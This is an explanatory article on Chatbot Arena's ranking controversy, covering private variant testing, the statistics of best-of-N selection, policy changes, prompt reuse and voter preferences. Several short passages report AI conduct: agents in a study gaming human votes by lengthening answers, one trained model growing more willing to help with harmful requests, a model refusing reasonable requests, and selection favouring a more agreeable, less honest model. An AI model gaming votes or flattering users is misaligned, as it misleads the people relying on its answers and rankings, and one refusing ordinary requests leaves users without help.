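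The last point is weaker than it sounds, because Cohere tested its private variants as part of the audit. Singh and colleagues say the company had never tested one before. But Cohere's experience does support the operators' case in another way, because the site let the company test privately once it knew about the option and asked.

Based on Arena's figures, the auditors also seem to have missed some variants. If Cohere's nine tests were two to three times as many as OpenAI's or xAI's, those companies ran roughly three to five each. The auditors found three from OpenAI, including one on the image leaderboard, and only one from xAI. The two counts cover slightly different periods, so tests in April may explain some of the gap.

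The auditors infer favouritism mainly from who took part. They found no private variants from academic laboratories and concluded that only certain providers had been told about the option. But academic laboratories may have had no unreleased models to test, or no means of running several at once. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, the operators said they tried to satisfy every request "within our capacity", but this doesn't explain whose requests came first when capacity ran short. The evidence shows that companies used private testing very unequally, but not whether the site turned anyone away or never told them about the option.

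### How many of the models were open?

Arena objected that the audit put open-source models at 8.8%, while Arena's own statistics, published on 27 April, showed open models at 40.9%. It said the auditors had left out models such as Llama and Gemma.

This dispute is about definitions. The audit counts fully open models (currently 8.9%) separately from open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma (29.7%). Together these make 38.6%, close to Arena's 40.9%, and the remaining difference may reflect the dates covered. Arena's complaint had some basis, because a reader who saw only the smaller number would have badly underestimated how often open models appeared. But Arena's figure does not undermine the audit's finding that proprietary models received most of the data.

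### The reply that missed the main complaint

The operators first responded on social media that they had designed their policy to stop companies from just reporting their highest test score, by publishing a score only for the model a company released. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, was disappointed by this answer because it skipped the point he found most interesting. A company could test dozens of variants, see all their scores and release the one that scored highest. The site would then follow its policy by publishing only that model's score, which would still be the company's highest.

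The operators also defended the practice itself. In a statement that The Decoder quotes, they argued that helping developers find the variant people like best is good for users. A company does have to choose among its candidate models somehow, and asking people is a reasonable way to do it. But that is an argument for testing privately before release, not for keeping the results private afterwards, when publishing them would no longer spoil an anonymous test.

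Willison himself proposed a modest change, a footnote beside each top-ranked model giving the number of variants its developer had tested and their scores. He could then judge whether a company had a strong family of models or one lucky or specially tuned winner.

Arena said the auditors had greatly exaggerated how many points a company could gain by choosing among variants, and it disputed their experiments with duplicate models and with training on the site's data. It did not deny the gap in sampling. It said it showed the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that large companies often had several of them.

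### Five recommendations and the current rules

Singh and colleagues ended their audit with five recommendations, which they had sent to the operators before publication. The table compares these recommendations with Arena's current policy, which is undated but appears to be newer than the 30 April 2026 version.

| The auditors' recommendation | Arena's current policy |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every model tested, including private variants, with no way to withdraw it | Not adopted for private variants; only the provider sees their results |
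| Set a public limit on private variants, for example three at a time per provider | Not adopted; providers may test several, "subject to our system's constraints" |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and fully open models | Not adopted; no quotas by type of licence |
| Choose pairings by the 2024 rule that reduces uncertainty fastest | Partly addressed; public models usually have an equal chance, with adjustments |
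| List every retired model | Adopted |

The first change was a public list of retired models, which the mid-2025 policy dates to 15 June 2025, less than two months after the audit. The list covers models retired from battles, so outsiders no longer have to infer a retirement from missing votes. A model that the site still lists as active but rarely shows could be missing from the list.

The sampling rule has changed more than once. In September 2025, LMArena (2025) still gave public models with higher or less certain scores a greater chance of selection. By April 2026 the chance was "typically uniform", though Arena (2026) said it might show some models more often, such as new and leading ones. The current policy keeps the equal starting point but drops the examples. It looks fairer, but it gives the operators more discretion because they no longer say which models their adjustments favour.

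### What a preliminary score fixes

In its reply to the audit, Arena's main proposal for dealing with developers choosing among variants was to label a score provisional if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. The label would stay until 2,000 new votes had come in after the model's release.

The rule the site adopted by September 2025 is broader, because it applies even if the developer tested only one variant. It is also vaguer, because the label stays until "enough fresh votes" have arrived, and the policy gives no number.

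Readers can see from the label that a score is new and may change, but not whether the model was the only one its developer tested or the best of 30. It is also unclear from the policy whether votes from before the release stop counting once the label is removed.

### Does the ranked model have to be the released one?

The rule that most directly addresses the Maverick case requires a company to confirm in writing that the model it tested is identical to the one it will release. The rule was not in the September 2025 policy but was in place by 30 April 2026.

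It applies only to what Arena calls "public early release", which lets a company have a model's score on the leaderboard before the model is officially out, as long as visitors to Chatbot Arena can already chat with it. The company must announce publicly that general release will follow within two weeks and keep the model available for at least 30 days. If the company misses the deadline, or the released model is different, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can test the public version.

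To repeat what Meta did with Maverick, a company would now have to make a false written statement and risk losing its place on the leaderboard. This is an improvement, but how well it works depends on someone noticing that the released model differs from the one tested, which may be difficult if the changes are small. Anyone can download a model with public weights and compare its replies, but a model that runs only on the company's own servers is much harder to check.

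A company that tests variants anonymously and releases one in the ordinary way does not have to sign anything. In that case, the safeguards are the preliminary label and new votes. If the public version is worse than the one tested, its score should fall as votes accumulate, though the launch publicity will be over by then.

Arena has also tightened the rules for models that are already public. Once it starts testing one, the provider cannot stop the test, and Arena will publish the score when the test is complete. The auditors wanted a similar rule for every model. But a provider can still withdraw a private variant partway through a test, and the public will never see its score.

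### The rule that stayed

Under the current policy, a company can still test as many private variants as the site has room for, and the site still shares the results only with that company. Neither the leaderboard rules nor the preliminary label requires anyone to disclose how many variants a company tested.

The site now has a financial reason not to limit private testing strictly, because the companies it ranks also buy its evaluations. LMArena put the annualized revenue from that business at just over $30 million in December 2025, and *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported that it had reached $100 million six months later. This doesn't prove that revenue influenced the rules, and the site already allowed companies to test several variants before it sold evaluations.

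In one respect, LMArena has become less open than it promised to be. In its mid-2025 policy, it said that from 1 July it would share all the votes behind the public leaderboard, with the models' names, so that anyone could reproduce the ranking. By 8 September it had removed that promise, and the policy referred only to "a fraction of the data", as the current version still does. The full set of public votes would have let outsiders check the sampling rates without running a script 150 times a day, though it would not have revealed how many unpublished variants a company had tried.

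## Why did fresh prompts not stop selection among private variants?

In best-of-N selection, a company tests N private variants and releases only the one that scored highest. Fresh prompts do not prevent this, because the company chooses by score and does not need to know what visitors asked.

### Choosing without seeing the questions

Suppose a company submits 27 identical copies of a model under 27 codenames. Nobody trains the copies on the site's prompts or changes them during the test. Their scores still differ slightly because each copy gets different prompts, opponents and voters. The company then publishes the highest score, which makes the model look better than it is.

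If a company tests 27 copies of the same model, at least one will almost certainly score a standard error or more above the model's true score. Each copy has about a 16% chance of scoring that high. If the scores are independent, the chance that none of the 27 does is 0.84 to the 27th power, or about 1%.

Singh and colleagues give a general proof in an appendix to their audit. If F is the chance that one score falls below some level, the chance that all N scores fall below it is F to the power N, which is smaller than F unless F is 0 or 1. The highest score is therefore higher on average than any single score, provided the scores vary. The proof doesn't depend on where the prompts came from, so it applies equally to a fixed exam and to questions that visitors have just typed.

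Fresh prompts rule out memorised answers, but an unbiased score for the chosen model also requires votes cast after the company chose it. If a company uses March's votes to pick a model, those votes will overstate how good that model is, even though every prompt was new to it.

### How much of the lead is luck?

Developers usually test several candidates that differ in their training data or settings, so the winner may lead partly because visitors prefer it. A short calculation can separate the effect of this preference from luck.

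Let σ be the standard error of each variant's score, and let τ be the spread (the standard deviation) of the variants' true scores. If luck and true scores both follow a bell curve and are independent, the measured scores have a spread of √(σ² + τ²). The other quantity needed is E[max], the average value of the highest of N random draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for ten, about 2.0 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. The winner's average lead over a typical variant is then

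lead = E[max] × √(σ² + τ²)

On average, luck and real difference contribute to an unusually high score in proportion to their variances, σ² and τ². Luck therefore makes up σ²/(σ² + τ²) of the lead, and real difference makes up the rest:

luck = E[max] × σ² / √(σ² + τ²)

real difference = E[max] × τ² / √(σ² + τ²)

With 1,000 votes per variant, the minimum the site requires to list a score, σ is about 11 points. If the 27 variants are identical, τ is zero, and chance alone puts the winner about 2.0 × 11 = 22 points above the average.

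Now suppose that τ is 20 points. This is an assumption, because companies do not publish the scores of the variants they reject. The measured scores then have a spread of about 22.8 points, and the winner leads by about 46. Of that lead, 11 points are luck and 35 are a real difference in how much this audience likes the variant. Luck adds less than it does among identical copies because a better variant is now more likely to win.

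| Variants tested | Luck if identical | Luck if τ is 20 | Real difference if τ is 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 10 |
| 3 | 9 | 4 | 15 |
| 10 | 17 | 8 | 27 |
| 27 | 22 | 11 | 35 |
| 50 | 25 | 12 | 39 |

These are large gains on a crowded leaderboard. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top model won only 58% of its votes against the model in 20th place. That is a gap of about 56 points, or roughly three points per place. At that density, 22 points of luck would equal about seven places, and a 46-point lead about 15.

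### What new votes remove

After a company releases the winning variant, new visitors vote on it. Their votes were not used to choose it, so they do not reflect the luck that helped it win.

How quickly the luck disappears depends on how the site treats the old votes. If it pools 1,000 votes from before the release with 3,000 from after it, the old votes make up a quarter of the total, and the 11 points of luck shrink to about three. If it uses only the new votes, the expected luck is zero from the start. In both cases the 35 points of real difference remain, because new visitors from the same crowd tend to like the same variant.

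Dropping the old votes leaves 3,000 instead of 4,000, which raises the score's standard error from about 5.5 points to 6.3. That loss of precision seems small compared with the benefit of removing the bias. Hays and colleagues also conclude that companies can't benefit from lucky private tests if the site collects fresh data at release and leaves the private votes out of the ranking. Arena's current policy doesn't make clear whether it does this.

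Fresh prompts do give some protection when a company tests in several rounds, training new variants from each winner. On a fixed exam, luck can build up across rounds because the company keeps choosing variants that happen to suit the same questions. Chatbot Arena collects new votes each round, so only luck from the last round affects the final score, though any real gain in appeal to the site's visitors still accumulates.

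### The auditors' simulation

Singh and colleagues used a simulation to estimate the effect of selection. They created a family of variants with an average score of 1200, generated battles for them, fitted scores with the Bradley–Terry model and recorded the highest score. They repeated this with different numbers of variants, up to 50.

The May 2025 revision of their paper gives two different results. The main text and an appendix report that testing 20 non-identical variants raises the best score by about 50 points, while a summary box reports a gain of about 100 points from ten variants. The 50-point figure is safer to use because the detailed description of the simulation supports it. The 100-point figure is probably left over from the first version, since Arena's criticism of that version also mentions a 100-point gain.

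Both figures depend heavily on how much the simulated variants differ. By the formula above, a gain of 50 points from 20 variants implies a spread of about 27 points in the measured scores. A gain of 100 from ten variants implies a spread of about 65. Two such variants picked at random would typically be more than 70 points apart, a larger gap than the one between first and 20th place in 2026. That seems too large for the final candidates of a single model.

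The audit also gives a formula for trying other assumptions. It replaces E[max] with √(2 ln N), a common approximation that is noticeably too high for small numbers of variants. For 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each, the auditors calculate 17.7 points of luck, but the exact average is about 14. If the variants' true scores have a spread of 20 points, they calculate a total gain of 56 points, but the exact figure is about 47.

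In another simulation, the auditors compared two families of models. Family A was weaker on average than Family B, but its developer tested several variants and published the best, while B's developer submitted only one. A's published variant could still rank above B's model.

Such a result might be right. Suppose A's variants average 1200 with a spread of 20 points, and B's single model has a true score of 1220. The best of A's 27 variants would have a true score of about 1235, so visitors would prefer the model A released to B's. But someone who took the ranking as evidence that A was better at building models would be mistaken, because A had only tested more of them.

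### Two experiments with Aya Vision

The auditors also ran two small experiments on the real site with Cohere's Aya Vision models, which accept images as well as text. In March 2025 they submitted two copies of the smaller version, Aya-Vision-8B, without disclosing that they were identical. They used only two copies to avoid taking up too much of the voters' time.

One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models scored between them. Each score had a 95% confidence interval of about 21 points on either side, so the intervals overlapped for more than half their length. Arena called the difference normal statistical noise and objected that the auditors had originally left out the intervals, which the revised audit includes.

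Arena was right that the gap was unremarkable. With errors of this size, two identical models would score at least 17 points apart more than a quarter of the time. But this doesn't refute the auditors, because best-of-N selection exploits such noise. A company that published only the 1069 score would have gained 17 points over the other copy without improving the model.

The second experiment used two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B. Both had reached the final round of Cohere's internal selection, and each was slightly better than the other on some benchmarks. One scored 1097 and the other 1059, with nine models between them.

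A gap of 38 points would occur only about 3% of the time if the two models were equally good, so visitors probably preferred one of them. Taken at face value, the result suggests a τ of about 24 points, close to the 20 assumed above. But one pair of models from one company is very weak evidence, and the true spread could be much smaller or larger.

### The site's estimate of 11 points

In its reply to the audit, Arena estimated that testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes would raise a score by only about 11 points, and that this gain would fade as new votes came in. A linked technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, explains that the estimate comes from simulating identical submissions, starting from real site data.

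The 11 points therefore estimate the effect of luck alone, and the comparable figure from the auditors is the one for identical variants, which is about 14 points when calculated exactly. Ties may explain most of the remaining difference, since each counts as half a win and makes scores vary less. At the tie rate reported in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, about 36% of votes, the expected effect of luck drops from 14 points to about 11, so the two sides hardly disagree about identical variants.

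*Feedback on Figure 7* makes two main criticisms of the audit's original simulation. First, it drew scores from a bell curve instead of fitting them to battles. The revised audit describes a simulation that does generate battles, which answers this criticism. Second, the size of the gain depended on a variance the auditors had chosen, which is still true of the revised version.

But the site's simulation is also based on an assumption that the variants are identical (τ = 0). Companies have little reason to test 50 copies of the same model when they could test 50 different ones. In the note, Arena replies that the auditors mixed up luck with real differences between models, and that helping a company find its best model is part of a benchmark's job. Arena therefore does not count the lasting part of the gain as bias.

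Luck alone matters more than the note's word "negligible" implies. The estimated effect of 11 points was worth about four places near the top of the leaderboard in early 2026. That estimate also assumes 3,000 votes, and the same calculation with 1,000 gives about 19 points.

### Is a lasting gain a real improvement?

Arena argued that any sizeable boost in a model's score has to come from "substantial model improvements".

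The argument is sound if a better model means one that Chatbot Arena's visitors prefer. In the worked example, the 35 lasting points would remain after any number of new votes, and visitors would get replies they liked more.

For any other purpose, the benefit depends on how closely visitors' preferences correlate with quality elsewhere. Let ρ be the correlation, among one company's variants, between their true Arena scores and their quality at another task, such as summarising contracts accurately. The winner is 1.75 standard deviations (35/20) above the average variant on Chatbot Arena, so its expected advantage on the other task is 1.75ρ standard deviations. If ρ is 0.8, the advantage is 1.4 standard deviations, and the company has probably released a better model all round. If ρ is 0.2, the advantage is only 0.35. If ρ is negative, selection on the site makes the released model worse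 at the other task.

Comparing all the models on the leaderboard would not reveal this correlation. Their Arena scores might agree well with exam results simply because large new models beat small old ones at nearly everything. But the final candidates for a single release perform similarly overall and are good at different tasks, according to Singh and colleagues, who note that a clear lead on Chatbot Arena can decide which one a company releases. When the candidates are equal overall, the one that visitors like most is likely to be weaker at something else.

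Selecting the variant with the most votes can also favour worse conduct. Suppose two candidates are equally capable, but one agrees more readily with users. If visitors enjoy being agreed with, that candidate will win, and it will keep its lead over thousands of new votes because the site is measuring their preference correctly. A company that picks the winner will then release the less honest model.

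The 30-place gap between the two versions of Llama 4 Maverick shows how much suiting an audience can affect a model's rank. It does not prove that Meta's customised version was worse at other work, since nobody outside Meta could test it properly. There is also no published estimate of ρ for any company's variants. Calculating one would require Arena scores and other test results for the rejected models, which companies keep private.

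### Remedies from the theory of reused tests

Organisers of machine-learning competitions met a similar problem years before Chatbot Arena. They keep a hidden set of test examples, score each team's submissions on it and show the results on a leaderboard. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes how a team that submits repeatedly can learn a little about the hidden examples from each score and start to fit its model to them without ever seeing them.

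The most direct way to remove the bias from this selection is to test the winner on examples that played no part in choosing it. Competition organisers have to hold back some data for this. Chatbot Arena receives new prompts every day, so it can run such a test more easily than almost any other benchmark, by ranking a model only on votes cast after its release. The company must also be unable to withdraw a disappointing result and try another variant, because that would restart the selection. Arena's rule that a company cannot stop the test of a public model helps prevent this.

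### Publishing every attempt

The auditors' preferred remedy was to publish the score of every variant. This would let readers estimate how much luck contributed to the winner's score, although it would not remove that luck.

Suppose a company had to publish all 27 scores, and their standard deviation was 23 points. A reader who knew that each score had a standard error of 11 could subtract the variances, 529 − 121 = 408, and estimate that the true standard deviation was about 20 points. Since 408 is 77% of 529, the reader should expect about 77% of the winner's lead to remain if the variants were tested again. If the winner led the average variant by 46 points, about 35 of them would probably be real.

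Without such a correction, companies still benefit from submitting more models, even when every submission is public and nobody tests in private. Hays and colleagues proved that in this case, under the standard ranking method, a company gains by entering an extra copy of a competitive model, as long as there are enough models and votes. The copy slightly changes the competition for every other model, but that effect is small when there are many votes, and the company gets another chance of coming first. For example, if ten companies each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them enters ten copies instead, its chance rises to 10 in 19, or 53%.

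The researchers then ran simulations based on the site's leaderboards from 1 January 2026, treating the published scores as the models' true strengths. Some models rose seven or more places with a single extra copy. The gains were larger on specialised leaderboards, such as those for coding and expert questions, where voters had compared each pair of models no more than about 30 times. The simulation assumed that voters followed the Bradley–Terry formula perfectly, so these gains came only from having too few votes.

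### Limiting what companies learn

A site can also give companies fewer chances or less information. The auditors suggest a limit of three private variants at a time. The best of three identical copies would be expected to gain nine points from luck, compared with 22 for the best of 27. But a company could test nine batches of three in a row and still try 27 variants. To prevent this, the limit would have to cover every variant tested before a release. It would also make testing less useful, since a developer with only three tries is less likely to find the variant people like best.

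Competition organisers have often rounded the scores they report or limited how often teams can submit, but Blum and Hardt considered these rules of thumb poorly understood. Their own method, the Ladder, shows a team a new score only if its latest submission beats its previous best by a set margin. Otherwise the old score stays, so the team learns very little from small, chance differences. They proved that the leaderboard remains accurate under this rule, even when teams adapt their submissions to earlier results, and showed that the method worked well on real submissions from a competition on the website Kaggle.

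The method is less effective if one participant has many accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the amount of test data needed to keep errors within a given limit grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts, so 27 accounts would require about 27 times as much data as one. Private variants under separate codenames are much like separate accounts, because each gets its own score.

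To apply the Ladder, Chatbot Arena would therefore have to treat all of a company's variants as one participant. It might report a new score only when a variant beat the company's previous best by twice the standard error of the difference, which is about 31 points when each variant has 1,000 votes. That would hide most lucky wins among identical copies, but it would also hide many real differences between variants, so companies that use the site to choose a model would probably object.

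Hays and colleagues propose letting companies submit as many models as they like but requiring each company to rank its own. If a model scores higher than any model its company ranked above it, the site lowers the lower-ranked model's score to match. Suppose a company submits two identical copies of a model and ranks A above B. If B scores higher, the site lowers B's score to A's. The company's best score is therefore always A's, so the second copy gains it almost nothing.

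The method also makes the ranking more accurate when companies know which of their models is better and report it honestly, but a company may have a reason to misreport the order. For example, it might have a strong proprietary model and a slightly weaker open one that could lead the open-model leaderboard. If it ranked the proprietary model first and that model scored low by chance, the open model's score would fall too, so the company might rank the open model first. To reduce this problem, the researchers suggest applying each company's order separately within each leaderboard.

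## How new are the prompts, and does training on old ones help?

Most prompts on Chatbot Arena are not very similar to any earlier prompt there. Fewer are new types of request, so developers can still prepare a model for next month's prompts by training it on last month's. There is decent evidence that this training helps, but the best-known experiment used an AI judge instead of human voters.

### New prompts and new kinds of prompt

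Suppose one visitor asks for a plain-English explanation of a lease clause, and a month later another asks for the same help with an employment contract. The second prompt is new, but a developer could already have trained a model on the first prompt and a few thousand like it to explain legal text in short, friendly sentences. Voters would probably prefer that model's reply.

The training was useful if the model now explains legal text better to everyone. But if it has only picked up habits that please people on one website, it has overfitted, and its score will overstate how well it does elsewhere.

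Chatbot Arena's prompts differ from what people ask elsewhere. Singh and colleagues noted in their 2025 audit that the site limited prompts to 12,000 characters, about 2,000 words, which kept out long contracts and reports. They also thought the site's visitors were disproportionately software developers, who like puzzles. One release of 33,000 conversations included dozens of questions that mentioned *Star Trek* but none that mentioned Chaucer.

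### How often prompts repeat

The auditors measured repetition using the requests Chatbot Arena sent to Cohere's models from November 2024 to April 2025. They couldn't use the site's published data because the site removes duplicates before releasing it. From 567,319 records, they kept 197,217 conversations in which the user wrote only one message.

They looked for exact matches and for prompts with almost the same meaning. For the near-matches, they used Cohere's embed-multilingual-v3.0 to represent each prompt's meaning as a list of numbers, then compared the lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. They counted any pair above 0.95 as near-duplicates.

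Removing duplicates shrank the data by 20.14% on average, and by 26.5% in March 2025. But repeats within a month don't help a developer prepare for the next month, and repetition between months was much lower. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025, or 9% counting near-duplicates.

Part of the 20% may come from battles between two of Cohere's own models, which would have entered the same prompt in its records twice. Cohere had several models on the site at once, and the peak came in a month when it was also testing private variants.

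Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* covers 355,575 battles from May to December 2024. On a typical day, about 75% of prompts were not similar to any from an earlier day. The operators measured similarity in meaning with an OpenAI program and set the threshold at 0.7, after reading pairs of prompts to judge when two meant the same thing.

The operators therefore counted about 25% of prompts as repeats, while the auditors found 9% from one month to the next. These results are compatible because the operators accepted looser matches and compared each prompt with all those from earlier days in their sample, not just those from the previous month. Cosine similarities from different programs are also not on the same scale.

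Many of the repeats are harmless. Greetings such as "hi" made up 2.1% of the data, but they have little effect on the ranking. Visitors also often tried the same prompt on several pairs of models in a row. Fewer than 1% of prompts appeared in widely used benchmarks, so memorising those benchmarks would give a model almost no advantage on the site.

Well-known puzzles are more of a problem. Visitors like to test new models by asking how many r's are in "strawberry", or whether 9.11 is bigger than 9.8. In the week of 8 August 2024, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, Arena recorded a large drop in the share of fresh prompts. A new model may therefore get the most predictable questions just as its first votes come in. Arena limits how many battles count for each common prompt, which should reduce this effect.

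Repeated prompts alone can't raise a score much. Suppose a developer prepares excellent answers to 9% of next month's prompts, and its model's win rate on those rises from 50% to 80%. The overall win rate rises to 52.7%, which adds about 19 rating points. A much larger gain would have to come from new prompts that are similar to old ones.

### How the mix of prompts changes

Training on old prompts helps less if visitors' interests change quickly, and they have changed a good deal over a year or two. Singh and colleagues found that the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Russian rose from 1% to 15.7% between April 2023 and December 2024. Chinese reached 16.4% in March 2024, when the site introduced a Chinese leaderboard, but had fallen to 6.2% by January 2025.

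The public data behind these figures end in August 2024, so the figures for later months depend on battles involving Cohere's models. That makes the sample smaller and the exact percentages less certain, but the general trend seems real. LMArena (2025) released 140,000 conversations from April to July of that year, slightly more than half of them in English.

Topics are harder to track, because an AI model has to label them. The auditors reported a long-term rise in mathematics, coding and multi-turn conversations. In mid-2025, LMArena found more coding prompts and more hard prompts, but less mathematics, creative writing and instruction-following. It attributed most of the fall in instruction-following to a new labelling model that applied the label more strictly, so the prompts themselves may have hardly changed.

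The site's design also affects what models have to answer. In the interface launched in May 2025, visitors can keep chatting after a vote, and both models in the new pair then receive the winning reply as part of the conversation. About 30% of votes came from these continuations. Including them lowered the scores of all of Google's Gemini models and raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

LMArena found that two Gemini models did better when the earlier replies also came from Gemini models, so their scores had dropped partly because they were continuing conversations that other models had started. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* reports that voters have also become harder to please, which can lower scores too.

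### When a retired model misses the change

A retired model collects no new votes, so its score reflects the prompts people typed while it was active. The auditors' simulation of four models and two kinds of task shows how this can also change the ranking of the remaining models.

The win rates in the audit's appendix rank the models B, C, A, D on the first task and A, D, B, C on the second. If the prompts shift from the first task to the second and all four models stay, the overall order is A, B, D, C. If D is retired halfway through, the order becomes B, A, C, D.

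Model A drops because it misses the wins it would have had against D on the second task, where it would have beaten D 80% of the time. C rises because it avoids losing to D on that task, which it would have done 90% of the time. Two of the three models A, B and C have swapped places and C has moved up, although none of them has changed.

The simulation does not show how much this affects the real leaderboard. The site's operators could find out by bringing back a few retired models and checking whether their scores hold up on current prompts, as LMSYS did with a version of GPT-4 in 2023.

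### Who receives the prompts and votes

A company that hosts its own model sees the prompts, but it needs the site to tell it which replies visitors preferred. The 20% samples that providers could request at the time of the audit included these votes. Arena says in its current policy that it shares conversation data with companies that test unreleased models, to help them improve those models.

Developers with no model on the site can use the samples it publishes. The 140,000 conversations released in July 2025 include users' votes, so a small laboratory can also train on real preferences, though on fewer and older ones than a large company can get.

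Singh and colleagues estimated from the number of battles each model appeared in that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of the site's data. With about three million votes and two models per battle, the site had sent out roughly six million requests. OpenAI would have received more than a million of them, compared with about 20,000 for an average open-weight model.

The estimate probably understates the gap. The leaderboard records leave out private variants, so companies that tested many of them received more data than their share suggests. Open-weight developers also see few of the prompts sent to their models when other companies host them. However, the shares overlap, because two companies receive the same prompt whenever their models are compared.

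The gap between companies and universities was far larger. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together received 62.8% of the data, 68 times as much as the Allen Institute for AI, Stanford, Princeton and Berkeley combined.

These figures show who could have trained on the prompts, but not who did. The auditors thought companies were probably using the data, because a high rank is worth so much, but had no direct evidence. A company can also benefit without training on the conversations themselves, for example by using them to decide how much coding or Russian to include in its other training data.

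### The auditors' training experiment

To estimate how much the data help, the auditors trained three versions of a Cohere model with seven billion parameters. The versions differed only in how much of the training material came from Chatbot Arena battles. The rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks. Each version trained on about 166,000 examples. In one version, 30% of these (roughly 50,000) came from the site, and in another, 70% (about 116,000) did.

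They then tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult English prompts that the site's team had selected from visitors' submissions. GPT-4o compared each reply with one from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and picked the better one. To check other abilities, the auditors also ran MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

| Share of training data from Chatbot Arena | Win rate against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | MMLU accuracy |
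|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms. If human voters had produced the same win rates, the gain would equal about 204 points on the Arena scale. Three quarters of the gain came with the first 30% of Arena data. With 500 prompts, a difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance, though the auditors trained each version only once.

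The MMLU results don't justify Singh and colleagues' conclusion that the gains were specific to Arena-style prompts. MMLU mostly tests knowledge, and a short round of training on conversations is unlikely to add much. Arena data could still have made the model more helpful to people who never visit the site. A better check would use open-ended questions from a different group of users.

The prompts may not explain all of the improvement, either. Battles contain replies from many companies' models, some much stronger than a seven-billion-parameter model, and training a model to imitate those replies could improve it whatever the prompts were. The auditors also don't describe checking the training examples for ArenaHard prompts, which came from the same site.

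### Is ArenaHard a fair substitute for voters?

In its reply to the audit, Arena said the 112% gain on ArenaHard was not evidence about Chatbot Arena, because ArenaHard is a static benchmark of 500 prompts with an AI judge and no human votes.

Arena was right that nobody should expect a gain of that size on the live site. An AI judge may reward different habits than a human voter would, and the ArenaHard prompts are harder than average and all in English. But the site's team published ArenaHard as a stand-in for its own ranking, and the auditors cite a 98.6% correlation between the two. The team therefore can't easily dismiss a large gain on ArenaHard as irrelevant.

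The 98.6% figure is also less reassuring than it sounds, because ranking very strong models above very weak ones is easy and raises the correlation across a whole leaderboard. Comparing similar models is harder. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten AI agents each train a chat model from the same base model, then asked people to vote on the resulting models on a separate site built like Chatbot Arena. A newer version of ArenaHard had a correlation of 0.85 with the human ratings. With only ten models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.96.

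The audit's experiment therefore makes it likely that training on Arena data raises a model's Arena score, but it provides little evidence of how much. A direct test would have been practical. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) put 13 models, including nine trained for the study, on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024 and collected 12,190 votes, more than 150 for each pair of models. That many votes would easily distinguish a 24% win rate from a 50% one.

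### What happened when people voted

Some of the best evidence that old votes help with new prompts comes from the site's own team. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025) describes a router, a program that reads each prompt and sends it to the model that voters are most likely to prefer for it. The developers trained the router on past Arena votes and entered it on Chatbot Arena as if it were a model. The best version ranked first, with a score of 1389.

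The router sent each prompt to another model to answer, using what it had learned from old votes about which models suited which kinds of prompt. This worked on prompts that visitors had only just typed. Some of its lead may be luck, because the team tested four versions in a total of 8,616 comparisons and highlighted the best. If all four were equally good, picking the top scorer would add about eight points. The result also doesn't show that a single model would gain as much from training on the same votes, since the router could draw on the strengths of many models.

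Huang and colleagues came closer to testing this in the second stage of their 2026 study. Each agent received 213 to 276 battles involving its own model, with the votes, and had three days to improve the model. People then voted on the new versions using new prompts. After a correction for length and formatting, eight of the ten models had moved closer in score to a reference model from Nvidia. The median gain was 28 points.

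This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence that votes help. The agents also had extra computing time and could use other data, and no comparison group trained for three days without the votes. Each model's score had a standard error of roughly 25 to 30 points, about as large as the median gain. The researchers measured every model against the same reference, so an error in the reference's score would make all ten look better or worse together.

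According to their records, the agents noticed incomplete answers, repetition and needless refusals, and tried to fix them, which most users would welcome. One agent decided that length was "the only lever" on votes and trained its model to write more. The model that improved most gained 172 points, and its median answer grew from 61 tokens (short pieces of text) to 508. But another model gained 98 points while its answers stayed about the same length, so the agents had found more than one way to please voters.

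The improvement barely showed up on benchmarks. Across 12 tests of ability, the typical model closed another 2% of the original gap between the base model and Nvidia's. One model gained 68 points with voters but lost 18 percentage points of its benchmark progress, largely because it stopped answering in the format the tests required.

The same model also became much more likely to help with harmful requests. Its score on StrongREJECT, a test where lower scores are safer, rose from 2.6 to 24.5. Three other models became safer on the same test, so training on votes does not always make a model less safe. The agents' instructions had not mentioned safety.

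## What do voters reward, and how easily can votes be moved?

Even when prompts are fresh, Chatbot Arena's rankings depend on which of two replies people pick. Voters tend to favour long, friendly and neatly formatted replies, and they have a weaker preference for replies that agree with them. The top models can be so close that very few votes decide which one comes first.

### Why a small model ranked so high

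In July 2024 OpenAI released GPT-4o mini, a small model that soon ranked near the top of Chatbot Arena. *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena*, a newsletter post from Interconnects, says few people would have expected to find it in the top three on a test of peak ability. The post reports that in battles between GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o mini broke its replies into lists and short lines, and Claude refused slightly too many requests.

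Voters had good reason to mark Claude down for refusing reasonable questions, since a refusal doesn't help the person asking. It is less clear whether they were right to reward the lists, because a list can make a recipe easier to follow but can also make a thin answer look thorough.

### How style control works

In August 2024 the site's organisers introduced style control, the correction for the look and length of replies. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains the method. Software first counts four features of each reply: its length in tokens, and its numbers of headers, lists and pieces of bold text. For each feature, it then compares replies A and B:

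style difference = (A − B) / (A + B)

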